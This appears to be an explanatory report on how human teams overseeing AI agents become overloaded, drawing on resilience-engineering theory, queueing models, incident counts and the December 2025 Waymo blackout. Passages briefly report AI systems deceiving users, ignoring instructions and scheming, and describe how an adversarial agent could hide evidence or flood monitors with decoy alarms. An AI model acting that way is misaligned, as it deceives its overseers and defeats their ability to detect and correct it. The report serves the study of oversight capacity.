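# How human teams overseeing AI agents become overloaded when incidents outpace their response

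## What an oversight team does and what it means for it to saturate

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands, using other software or steering a vehicle, without a person choosing each step. An oversight team is a group of people who monitor deployed agents, answer their requests, investigate their failures and can stop them. One team usually watches many agents, on the assumption that most will need no help most of the time.

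That assumption can fail when one flaw affects hundreds of agents in the same minute, or when a single agent does damage faster than anyone can read its logs. Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations adapt to surprise and how that ability runs out. Its researchers use "saturation" to mean that a team has used up its range of responses while demand continues.

### The work, step by step

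Suppose a company runs two hundred coding agents, and one of them starts deleting old log files to free disk space. Someone has to notice, either from a monitor's alert or from a gap in the records. Someone then has to work out why the agent deleted the files, because the right response depends on the cause. A user may have asked for the deletions, the agent may have misread an instruction, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a file that the agent opened.

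The team then decides whether to pause this agent, pause all two hundred, or let the work go on while somebody looks further. Pausing everything is safe in one sense, but it stops two hundred pieces of work that people are waiting for. To carry out the decision, the team kills a process, revokes the agent's credentials or cuts a machine off from the network. To restore service, it recovers the files, checks what else the agent did before the alert, and restarts the agent. Finally, the team learns from the incident by finding the cause and changing a permission or a monitoring rule so that it does not happen again.

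All the steps need time from the same people. Learning is the easiest to postpone, since nobody complains that day if it is skipped, but a team that postpones it will see the same incident again. Routine requests also take up these people's time. For example, an agent that asks permission to install a package distracts whoever is reading the deletion alert.

Few organisations have a single department with this job. At an AI laboratory the work falls to security engineers who look for intrusions, researchers who read transcripts of what agents did, and engineers who run the computers for training and testing. At a company that uses agents in its business, the employee who launched an agent typically approves its requests. On-call engineers and the security operations centre (the staff who monitor the company's systems for attacks) take whatever that employee cannot handle. Operators of robotaxi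 fleets employ remote staff to answer queries from stopped vehicles, and field crews to recover the vehicles that remote staff cannot get moving. Many of these people have other duties, and one group may not know how busy the others are.

### Woods's account of how capacity runs out

The best-developed theory of saturation comes from David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of resilience engineering. Woods published the theory of graceful extensibility in 2018 and derived it from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) restates these assumptions for software engineers. According to the post, both sound banal, yet designers ignore them remarkably often. Because its resources are finite, an oversight team can handle only so much, and continuing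 change will eventually push it to that limit, however well it prepared for the events it could foresee.

How a team behaves near its limit depends on its adaptive capacity, which is its existing potential to change how it works when events demand it. The potential must already exist because responding to a surprise depends on earlier investments, a point central to what Woods (2019) calls being "poised to adapt". For an oversight team, such investments might be a second engineer who knows the agent platform, a tested script that pauses every agent at once, or a standing agreement to borrow people from another group.

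A team's margin is the responses and resources it still has available before it saturates. Counting idle people is a poor way to measure it. If four of six team members are busy and neither of the other two knows how to restart the platform, the team has no margin for a platform failure.

Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises push it to its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains the idea through operators who face a failure that nobody designed for. They have no procedure to follow, so they improvise and change the system until it works again. A team with excellent written procedures for known failures may still be brittle when it meets a new one.

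Woods organises the theory into ten "proto-theorems" in three groups, which cover how to manage the risk of saturation, how adaptive units in a network support each other, and how they get around constraints. In practice, the theory implies that units should adapt before they saturate. Fire commanders already do this by holding crews in reserve, because waiting until the need for help is certain means asking too late. Each unit also depends on neighbours in the network to lend it spare capacity, since none can maintain enough of its own.

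Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, applies the theory to AI agents and lists adapting before saturation as one of five design directions. The slides rely on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, in which Rayo and colleagues traced how cockpit automation helped or hindered the crew. The comparison is reasonable because pilots also supervise several automated systems that affect each other. But since something went wrong on all of these flights, they can show how trouble develops but not how often.

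### Three ways in which adaptive systems break down

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three patterns and illustrates them with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

Decompensation is a two-phase failure in which a team first compensates for a growing disturbance, then runs out of capacity and quickly loses control. For example, a retailer's AI customer-service agents might start to offer wrong refunds after an error in a price feed. An automatic filter holds back suspicious refunds, and two reviewers sort through them. For three hours almost no wrong refund reaches a customer, so the chart that managers watch stays flat. Meanwhile, the reviewers' backlog grows from 50 cases to 2,000. Then the filter's storage fills up, held refunds start to go out unchecked, and the chart jumps within minutes.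 The backlog would have given managers hours of warning, but they were watching only results, which looked fine while the team could compensate. A similar problem appears in the aviation cases, where automated systems that compensated for other automation's misbehaviour could carry an aircraft into unusual states from which the crew found it even harder to recover.

Groups work at cross-purposes when each does what makes sense locally but the overall result gets worse. In a hypothetical software company, the security group revokes the credentials of thirty agents that are behaving strangely. The platform group runs a recovery program that treats any agent without credentials as crashed, so it issues new credentials and restarts the agent. Security then revokes the new credentials too. Both groups are doing their jobs well, but the repeated work occupies people in both, and neither can see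 the whole loop.

The remaining pattern is reliance on outdated behaviour, in which a team keeps doing what used to work. Suppose that for a year a team has fixed misbehaving agents by restarting them, which worked because the misbehaviour came from crashes and corrupted sessions. A new version of the agent keeps notes in shared storage and reads them when it starts, so the same misbehaviour now returns after a restart. The team restarts it nine times before anyone questions the remedy. Overload makes this pattern more likely because questioning a remedy takes time that a busy team doesn't have.

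### How saturation differs from its neighbours

Understaffing is a lasting shortage of people, while saturation is an event that can happen even to a generously staffed team if a surge is large enough. A useful measure of understaffing is utilisation, the rate at which work arrives divided by the maximum rate at which the team can complete it. An understaffed team has high utilisation even on an ordinary day, but it can sometimes avoid saturation by load shedding, which means deliberately refusing, delaying or switching off some work so that it can handle the rest. More staff would help with both problems, but they can only prevent saturation if they are uncommitted when the surge comes, and managers under pressure to cut costs tend to see uncommitted staff as waste.

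A team can miss a single alarm without being saturated. Someone looks away, or a threshold is wrong, and the remedy is a better alarm. When a team is saturated, it misses alarms in clusters because nobody is free to look. The aviation re-analysis found that alert overload can obscure the cues a crew needs for diagnosis, so an investigator who finds one missed alarm should check how many others were sounding at the time. An empty queue is weak evidence either way, since reviewers can keep it empty by approving requests they have not read.

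A team that lacks authority looks saturated from outside, because in both cases the harm continues and nobody stops it. Suppose an engineer understands a problem at 2:00 but waits until 2:40 for a director's permission to pause the agents. The team has the capacity to respond but cannot use it. It needs decision rights, an explicit statement of who may pause, isolate or restart a system. A stop by default, which halts an activity unless someone establishes in time that it is safe to continue, would also help. The two problems can merge if one director must approve every pause, because on a night with many incidents the director's attention runs out.

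### Can the theory be wrong?

A fair objection to Woods's proto-theorems is that they are hard to falsify. An analyst can attribute a team's collapse to saturation and its ability to cope to graceful extensibility, so either outcome fits the theory. No observation could refute its premises that resources are finite and that change continues. The theory is also largely verbal and lacks the mathematical precision that the word "proto-theorem" suggests. It doesn't give the number of incidents per hour at which a particular team will fail.

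The reply is that the theory earns its keep by directing attention to signs that people can measure before a collapse. Some examples for an oversight team:

- the age of the oldest alert that nobody has examined
- the share of the team with no task at the busiest hour
- the time between a call for help and the arrival of someone useful
- the number of incident reviews that the team has put off

Decompensation can also be tested. A team's results should stay flat while its effort climbs, then worsen abruptly. If its errors rise in step with its load from the beginning, the pattern does not fit that team. Engineers have defined margin exactly in at least one setting. Woods points to work by Farjadian and colleagues on flight control, where margin is the remaining range of an actuator, the device that moves a control surface, before it reaches its limit.

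A human team has no such natural scale, so the objection partly holds. The theory is a good guide to what to record, but without those records it is a weak basis for explaining afterwards why a team failed. A claim of saturation is roughly as credible as the evidence on backlog, delay and committed staff.

### Fast, numerous and adversarial load

Three kinds of load can use up an oversight team's margin, and they do so differently.

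Whether a team can keep up with a failure depends on tempo, which is how fast events develop compared with how fast the team can understand them and act. If an agent can do its damage in two minutes and a person needs ten to understand the situation, hiring more people to read it won't help. Tempo can also change during an event. The aviation re-analysis found that misbehaving automation can speed a situation up, including in phases of flight that leave the crew less time for diagnosis than they expect.

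Failures can overload a team through their number alone. Each may be simple, and the team could clear all of them if they came one by one. The danger is a common-cause surge, in which one event or flaw affects many agents and their requests or failures arrive together. Suppose a thousand agents each need help once in an eight-hour shift. If their problems are unrelated, the team gets about two requests a minute. If they all run into the same broken service at noon, the team gets a thousand requests at once, though the daily total is the same. Backups don't necessarily protect against this, because hidden dependencies between automated systems can let a single fault disable the backups too, as the aviation cases also showed.

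Adversarial failures come from an actor working against the team, either a human attacker or an agent pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. An adversary can hide evidence, wait for the night shift, change method after each countermeasure, or set off a hundred harmless alarms to cover one that matters. The team therefore has to put effort into checking whether its own instruments are accurate. Adversarial load often comes with the other kinds, because an attacker who uses AI agents can also cause incidents quickly and in large numbers.

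### Are incidents outgrowing response?

Whether oversight teams face a growing risk of saturation depends on how many agents run, how often each one causes an incident, how long an incident takes to handle, and how many people handle incidents. If the number of agents rose 4.6-fold while the staff and the time per incident stayed the same, the incident rate per agent would have to fall by 78% to keep the load on each person level. If the staff also grew by half, the rate would still have to fall by 67%.

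The 4.6 figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combined chip sales with measurements of how well each chip serves agent workloads, and found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This is an estimate of how much the hardware could run, not of how many agents were running, since owners may leave chips idle or use them for something else.

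Figures on actual use are narrower. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's researchers use agents by valuing that use at the prices outside customers pay. These researchers are probably among the heaviest users anywhere, and a rise in spending can reflect longer or costlier runs as well as more agents. Monthly doubling would also multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year, so it cannot last long. Epoch AI has separately warned that computing power will likely run short if current trends continue, particularly for the long tasks that agents do. A shortage would raise prices and slow adoption. However, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, counting each continuously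 running session as one agent. They leave open whether there will be demand for so many.

Incident counts are rising too, though the size of the rise depends heavily on who is counting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Many of the entries don't involve agents. For example, incident 1697, on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The growth rate can also change after publication because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

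The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a broader automated monitor of AI incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, compared with an average above 300 over recent months.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory in Britain with government funding. The Observatory collects cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, deceived them or ignored instructions. Its July 2026 figure made headlines because it had nearly doubled in a month. Sina's Chinese-language news item *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July, 158 in June and 1,664 so far in 2026. If that total runs from January to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240, so the jump partly reflects an unusually quiet June,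 and July was about 28% above the earlier average. Researchers found faster growth over a longer period when they searched some 183,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X. They found 698 incidents of scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold.

Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory depends on people posting about their experiences on X, and that most of this year's cases came from software developers. An incident is counted only if someone notices it, thinks it important and posts about it, so the observatory expects its figures to be too low. Publicity can also push the figures up, because people who have read about misbehaving agents are more likely to recognise one and post about it. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor,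 treats a news story about the observatory's July count as a separate incident, so the two counts are not independent.

Companies see far more incidents than the public does. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a September 2026 Axios report of at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Even allowing for different definitions, this is at least ten times the observatory's total for the year. It is also closer to an oversight team's workload, because someone must examine an incident to find out that it is harmless. New disclosure rules will distort the trend further. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a reporting scheme released alongside six newly disclosed incidents. A company that discloses more incidents will appear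 to have more of them, even if its agents behave as before.

Polls from June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident had not detectably increased since the release of Claude Fable 5, a highly capable Anthropic model. This is evidence against the idea that rising AI capability has already produced a general wave of successful attacks. But the polls covered only a few months and only harm that members of the public noticed, so they provide little information about the load inside companies. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. If so, a flat count of incidents could mean either few incidents or poor detection.

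No public data series appears to track how many people oversee agents at AI laboratories, companies that use agents or fleet operators, or how many agents each person on shift watches. Headcount alone would not show whether teams are keeping up, since better tools can let one person handle more incidents. Judging that would also require data on how long alerts wait before a human first looks at them and what share no human ever examines. Without these figures, the claim that incidents are outgrowing response is plausible for organisations whose use of agents is multiplying, but unproven for the industry as a whole. Better evidence comes from single events in which somebody recorded both the incidents that arrived and what the people on duty managed to do about them.

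## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker, a process Waymo calls Remote Assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers answer requests as they come in rather than watching particular cars, and the software can use or reject their advice. Almost all of this oversight team's work arrives as a queue, which makes it a good case for studying saturation with numbers.

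On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reported that this was nearly one-third of the electricity company PG&E's customers in the city. By early evening Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could answer promptly, and stationary robotaxis were blocking buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

### From dark signals to blocked streets

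Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for some hours the cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal. Responses slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next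 day.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments report that a Waymo was in the way when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them. A disabled Waymo later blocked an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. When firefighters left for another fire at 5:32, the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called the hotline about a car blocking a nearby street was still on hold at 5:53.

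Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. By the city's account, they spent most of that time on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that one call lasted 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That call made up a third of the total. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for someone trying to clear the way for an ambulance.

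The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers are higher because its employees prioritized running the service over writing reports. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

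### How many cars and how many people

According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, told regulators on 9 January that the number of stalled vehicles was confidential. Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

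KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stops as that many stalled robotaxis. Each car stopped about twice on average, and some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as when a car waited behind another stationary vehicle. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other 64 or so someone had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car twice. City records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents.

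Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first public account, appeared three days after the blackout and emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of those crossings would have involved no long stop. The harm came from a minority of cars that stopped at the same time in the same streets.

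The best available staffing figure is from two months after the blackout. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, put the smaller December fleet at more than 2,500. The number of agents on duty on the evening of the blackout is not public. SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives declined at the March hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to the operating fleet.

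Fewer than 70 people could clear a blocked street. The 70 agents on duty worldwide include the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and works with the emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. All of its members work in the United States, while about half of the 70 agents work in the Philippines, as Waymo told a US senator in answers covered by Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The team therefore had at most about 35 people on duty, and probably fewer.

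A staffing ratio means little unless we also know how often each car sends a request and how long an answer takes. If an answer takes one minute, an agent with 43 cars can keep up as long as each car sends fewer than about 1.4 requests an hour. That may be enough on a normal day, but a car in a district without working signals might reach a dark intersection every two minutes. If all 43 cars were there, the agent would fall behind even if only one crossing in twenty produced a request.

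### Why delay grows faster than load

In the simplest queue, one worker handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ an hour. The worker can complete μ an hour on average, and the time per request varies at random (in the standard model it follows an exponential distribution). As long as λ is below μ, the mean time from sending a request to receiving the answer is

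W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula follows from two equations. When a new request arrives, an average of L others are already in the system. It must wait for all of them and then for its own handling, so W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of requests in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so L = λW (Little's law). Substituting this into the first equation gives W(μ − λ) = 1.

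If a worker can complete 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes, and 10 arrive each hour, a request takes an average of 6 minutes from arrival to completion. At 18 arrivals an hour the average is 30 minutes, and at 19 it doubles to an hour. At 20 or more there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.

Delay rises this steeply because a worker cannot save idle time for later. Ten free minutes at 2:00 do not help with a cluster of requests at 2:30. As utilisation rises, the worker has less free time between clusters to catch up, so requests from one cluster are still waiting when the next arrives.

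Large teams do much better in ordinary conditions, because a request has to wait only if everyone is busy. In an invented example, twenty reviewers can each clear 20 requests an hour, 400 in all, and normally receive 240, so their utilisation is 60%. By the standard formula for queues with many workers, about one request in forty would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about half a second. A manager seeing these figures could easily conclude that the team is too big.

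Then 600 requests arrive in an hour. The reviewers clear 400, which leaves 200 waiting. A request that arrives at the end of that hour waits half an hour for a reviewer. When arrivals fall back to 240 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by 160 requests an hour, so it needs another 75 minutes to clear it. The table compares this team with two larger ones and leaves out small random variations.

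| | 20 reviewers | 24 reviewers | 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the team can clear per hour | 400 | 480 | 600 |
| Utilisation in a normal hour | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Requests waiting after the surge hour | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Delay for a request arriving at that point | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | none |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | 75 minutes | 30 minutes | none |

Adding four reviewers, a 20% increase in staff, halves the worst delay and shortens the recovery by 60%. Preventing the backlog takes ten extra reviewers, and a team of that size would be idle for 60% of a normal hour.

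### One event that affects every car

The daily averages in this example would almost completely hide the surge, when some requests wait half an hour. Over 24 hours, the original team receives an average of 255 requests an hour, 64% of what it can handle, and the mean wait is a little over two minutes.

More fundamentally, planning from ordinary days assumes that cars request help independently. If they did, the hourly count would vary little, because some cars would have difficulty while others had none. With an average of 240 requests an hour, nearly all hours would bring between 200 and 280. A planner would never expect an hour with 600, which is more than twenty standard deviations above the average. In a blackout, however, the cars all meet dark signals because of the same fire, so their requests rise together and an hour with 600 becomes likely.

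When requests for help are independent, a fleet four times as large has hourly swings in requests only twice as large, so a company can safely employ fewer remote workers per car as it grows. In a common-cause surge, however, requests rise in proportion to the number of affected cars. A company that has reduced its staffing per car therefore has less margin per car for a blackout than it had when it was small. Waymo may be an example. It said that it had introduced the confirmation checks during early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to its current scale.

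Serving several cities from one pool of remote staff provides some protection, since staff can help cars in San Francisco while Phoenix is quiet. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase remote assistance to match. A shared pool would help much less if a faulty software update caused problems in every city on the same day.

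### What waiting cars do to the queue

The simple model fails for stalled cars in two ways, one of which helps the team. A car that is waiting for an answer sends no further confirmation requests, so the number of requests waiting can never exceed the number of cars. In another hypothetical example, 300 cars each need a confirmation after ten minutes of driving, and the team can answer 400 requests an hour. If answers were immediate, the cars would send 1,800 requests an hour, and the simple model would predict a queue that grows forever. But each car must wait for an answer before it can drive on and send another request, so it gets an answer once every 45 minutes, drives for ten minutes and stands still for 35.

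At that point about 233 of the 300 cars are stationary, but the queue has stopped growing because requests arrive exactly as fast as the team answers them. A supervisor who watched only the rate of incoming requests would see 400 an hour, which looks manageable. The number of stationary cars and the age of the oldest request would show the backlog much better.

Waiting cars also create work that the model leaves out. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, pointed out that some of the robotaxis in pictures from that Saturday were blocking other robotaxis. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's systems treat every car as independent. Waymo's Rider Support staff also contact passengers when a trip breaks off, dispatchers call the hotline, and field crews have to drive through the same congestion to reach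 the car. A request that a remote worker could have answered in a minute at 5 pm can require several people by 6 pm.

Smith also suspected that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith was speculating before Waymo had explained what happened, and considered other possibilities, such as a loss of wireless communication or cars that rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but does not establish whether the company sorted its requests badly. It may have, since hotline callers with an ambulance behind a stopped car waited on hold, and according to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system.

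The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog would produce this lag because it outlasts the surge that caused it. People may also sit behind a stationary car for some time before they call the city, which could account for part of the lag.

### Fewer requests, fewer cars or more people

Waymo prefers to reduce how often its software needs human help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. In the invented example of the twenty reviewers, cutting the surge from 600 requests to 400 would prevent the backlog without new hires.

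Whether removing the check is safe depends on how often a remote agent's answer changed what a car did. If agents almost always confirmed that the car could go, the check delayed cars and added little safety. But if they regularly held cars back from dangerous crossings, removing it reduces delays at the risk of more collisions. Waymo has attributed the check to "an abundance of caution" but did not say in its blog post or its filing how often agents told a car to wait. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether cars can cross safely without the check, because an unknown number of them had human confirmation. The fix is also specific to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause.

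Withdrawing the fleet works whatever caused the surge, provided it happens early. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems. In the example, the backlog grows by 200 requests an hour, so a manager who stops the surge after fifteen minutes has 50 requests waiting, which the team can clear in under eight minutes.

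It is less obvious when that moment came on 20 December. One Waymo in the way of a fire crew at 2:20 pm was weak evidence of a fleet-wide problem, since the city had recorded six incidents on an ordinary Saturday. The hotline calls that began at around 3 pm were a stronger sign. By 5 pm the company's own request data showed the surge, and the suspension came 55 minutes later. A suspension also has drawbacks. It removes transport on a day when some train stations are closed, and it does not move cars that are already stuck. Depots may be unable to take the whole fleet at once, particularly if they have also lost power. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves.

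More staff would help with every kind of surge, but only if they are available immediately. If ten extra reviewers joined the original twenty at the end of the surge hour, the worst delay would fall from 30 minutes to 20, and the backlog would take 33 minutes to clear. Four extra reviewers present from the start would cut the worst delay to 15 minutes and clear the backlog in 30. A company that relies on calling people in should therefore measure how long they take to begin useful work. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

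Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the March hearing, doubted that staff in the Philippines could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, a trivial difference compared with a wait of several minutes. But location did matter because the Philippine staff were not on the team that could move stopped cars, so half of the workforce could not help when the task changed from confirming a crossing to clearing a street.

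The most useful change Waymo has announced may be an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Withdrawing cars and reinforcing the human team both depend on somebody noticing the surge in its first minutes, and in December almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

### Koopman's reading and Waymo's

Koopman judged that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure", not a software failure, because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis that needed help at once. Waymo also said that a spike in requests had led to a backlog and slow answers, but it disagreed about how much blame it deserved. It called the blackout a novel challenge and named the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals as the main causes of the gridlock. In its January filing it argued that the event raised no safety or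 reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking. At the March hearing its programme manager for incident response, Sam Cooper, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" of that evening.

The evidence favours Koopman's view that Waymo could have foreseen the trouble. The cars had handled smaller outages with the same checks, so the company knew that dark signals produced requests, and it knew how fast its fleet was growing. It had also been warned about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed that problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In Woods and Branlat's terms, this looks like reliance on outdated behaviour, since Waymo kept a precaution that suited a small fleet after the fleet had become too large for it.

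Koopman's distinction between software and management is slightly too sharp, because engineers designed the cars to stop in a traffic lane while waiting for advice. Smith argues that automated driving systems should have to meet a minimum standard for the state they end up in when they cannot continue. A car that pulled over before requesting help would still have waited in the queue, but it would have blocked far fewer people.

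It is harder to say how well the case fits the theory of saturation. The long delays and the backlog are well documented, and several hours of apparently normal driving followed by a sudden decline look like decompensation. But confirming that requires evidence that the remote staff were working harder and harder between noon and 5 pm. Waymo has not released hourly request counts, and the load may have jumped at 5 pm, when darkness fell and evening traffic built up.

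### What regulators and Waymo have changed

Besides the alert and the blackout marking, Waymo said it had trained its hotline staff further, revised its procedures for power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It could not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added. The emergency and fire departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

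State regulators then made part of it compulsory. The California Department of Motor Vehicles announced the rules, adopted on 28 April, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an electronic no-go zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and allow the department to limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

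These rules address the city's worst experiences, but not the confirmation queue. A company could meet the 30-second limit by moving staff from confirmations to the phones, but more cars would then stall. The two-minute rule covers the instruction to leave, but a car stuck in gridlock cannot follow that instruction. The power to limit fleets could matter more in the long run. Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. San Francisco asked for emergency plans that expand as the fleet does, a step towards matching deployment to response capacity.

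Other authorities have moved more slowly. San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to take up disaster planning early in its rulemaking. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision published in September, deals with exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and similar administrative matters, and leaves the proceeding open. Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations.

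The first of two later tests of the remedies came on 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie took the matter to the state, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). An empty battery is an extreme example of how waiting creates more work, because remote staff can't get the car moving again.

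In November a storm flooded streets in the city, and several robotaxis that could not get through caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service there, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. As in the blackout, it did so only after its cars were already blocking traffic. Marking a blackout on the map does not help a car facing deep water or a crowd leaving a fireworks show, and such situations are becoming more varied as the company expands. By August it was deploying cars to 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

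## Emergency care: a hospital department and an ambulance control room that lost control

The blackout offers little evidence of how a team behaves as it approaches saturation. Researchers and investigators studied the staff much more closely in two older cases from emergency care. A hospital emergency department lost track of its patients during an evening shift and then recovered, and London's ambulance control room lost track of its ambulances on a day with ordinary demand.

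### An evening in free fall

The emergency physicians Robert Wears and Shawna Perry first reported the hospital case in 2006. It is called "free fall", after the staff's description of the shift. *Minding the Gaps* (Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, 2008) retells the case and describes how staff changed the way they worked as demand grew.

On a routine day, the emergency department's staff adjusted without visible effort. When the load rose, one key person would notice that things were getting worse and find extra resources, for example by moving some patients into the hallway. If that was not enough, the whole department treated only life-threatening illness. It also had a plan for reorganising all its work after a catastrophe such as a natural disaster.

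The department was very large and had five adjoining units. One held only boarders, patients whom the hospital had admitted but could not yet give a bed. The evening shift began at 15:00 with 43 boarders. Of these, 28 filled the boarders' unit, and the other 15 were in the acute care areas and the hallway. All four critical care bays in the acute care unit held admitted patients on ventilators.

During the shift-change rounds, an ambulance brought in a critically ill patient. Five more arrived over the next four hours, along with many seriously ill people, some with suspected heart attacks. The staff filled every treatment space and every spot that could hold a stretcher. Then they ran out of stretchers and put new patients in chairs near the nursing station.

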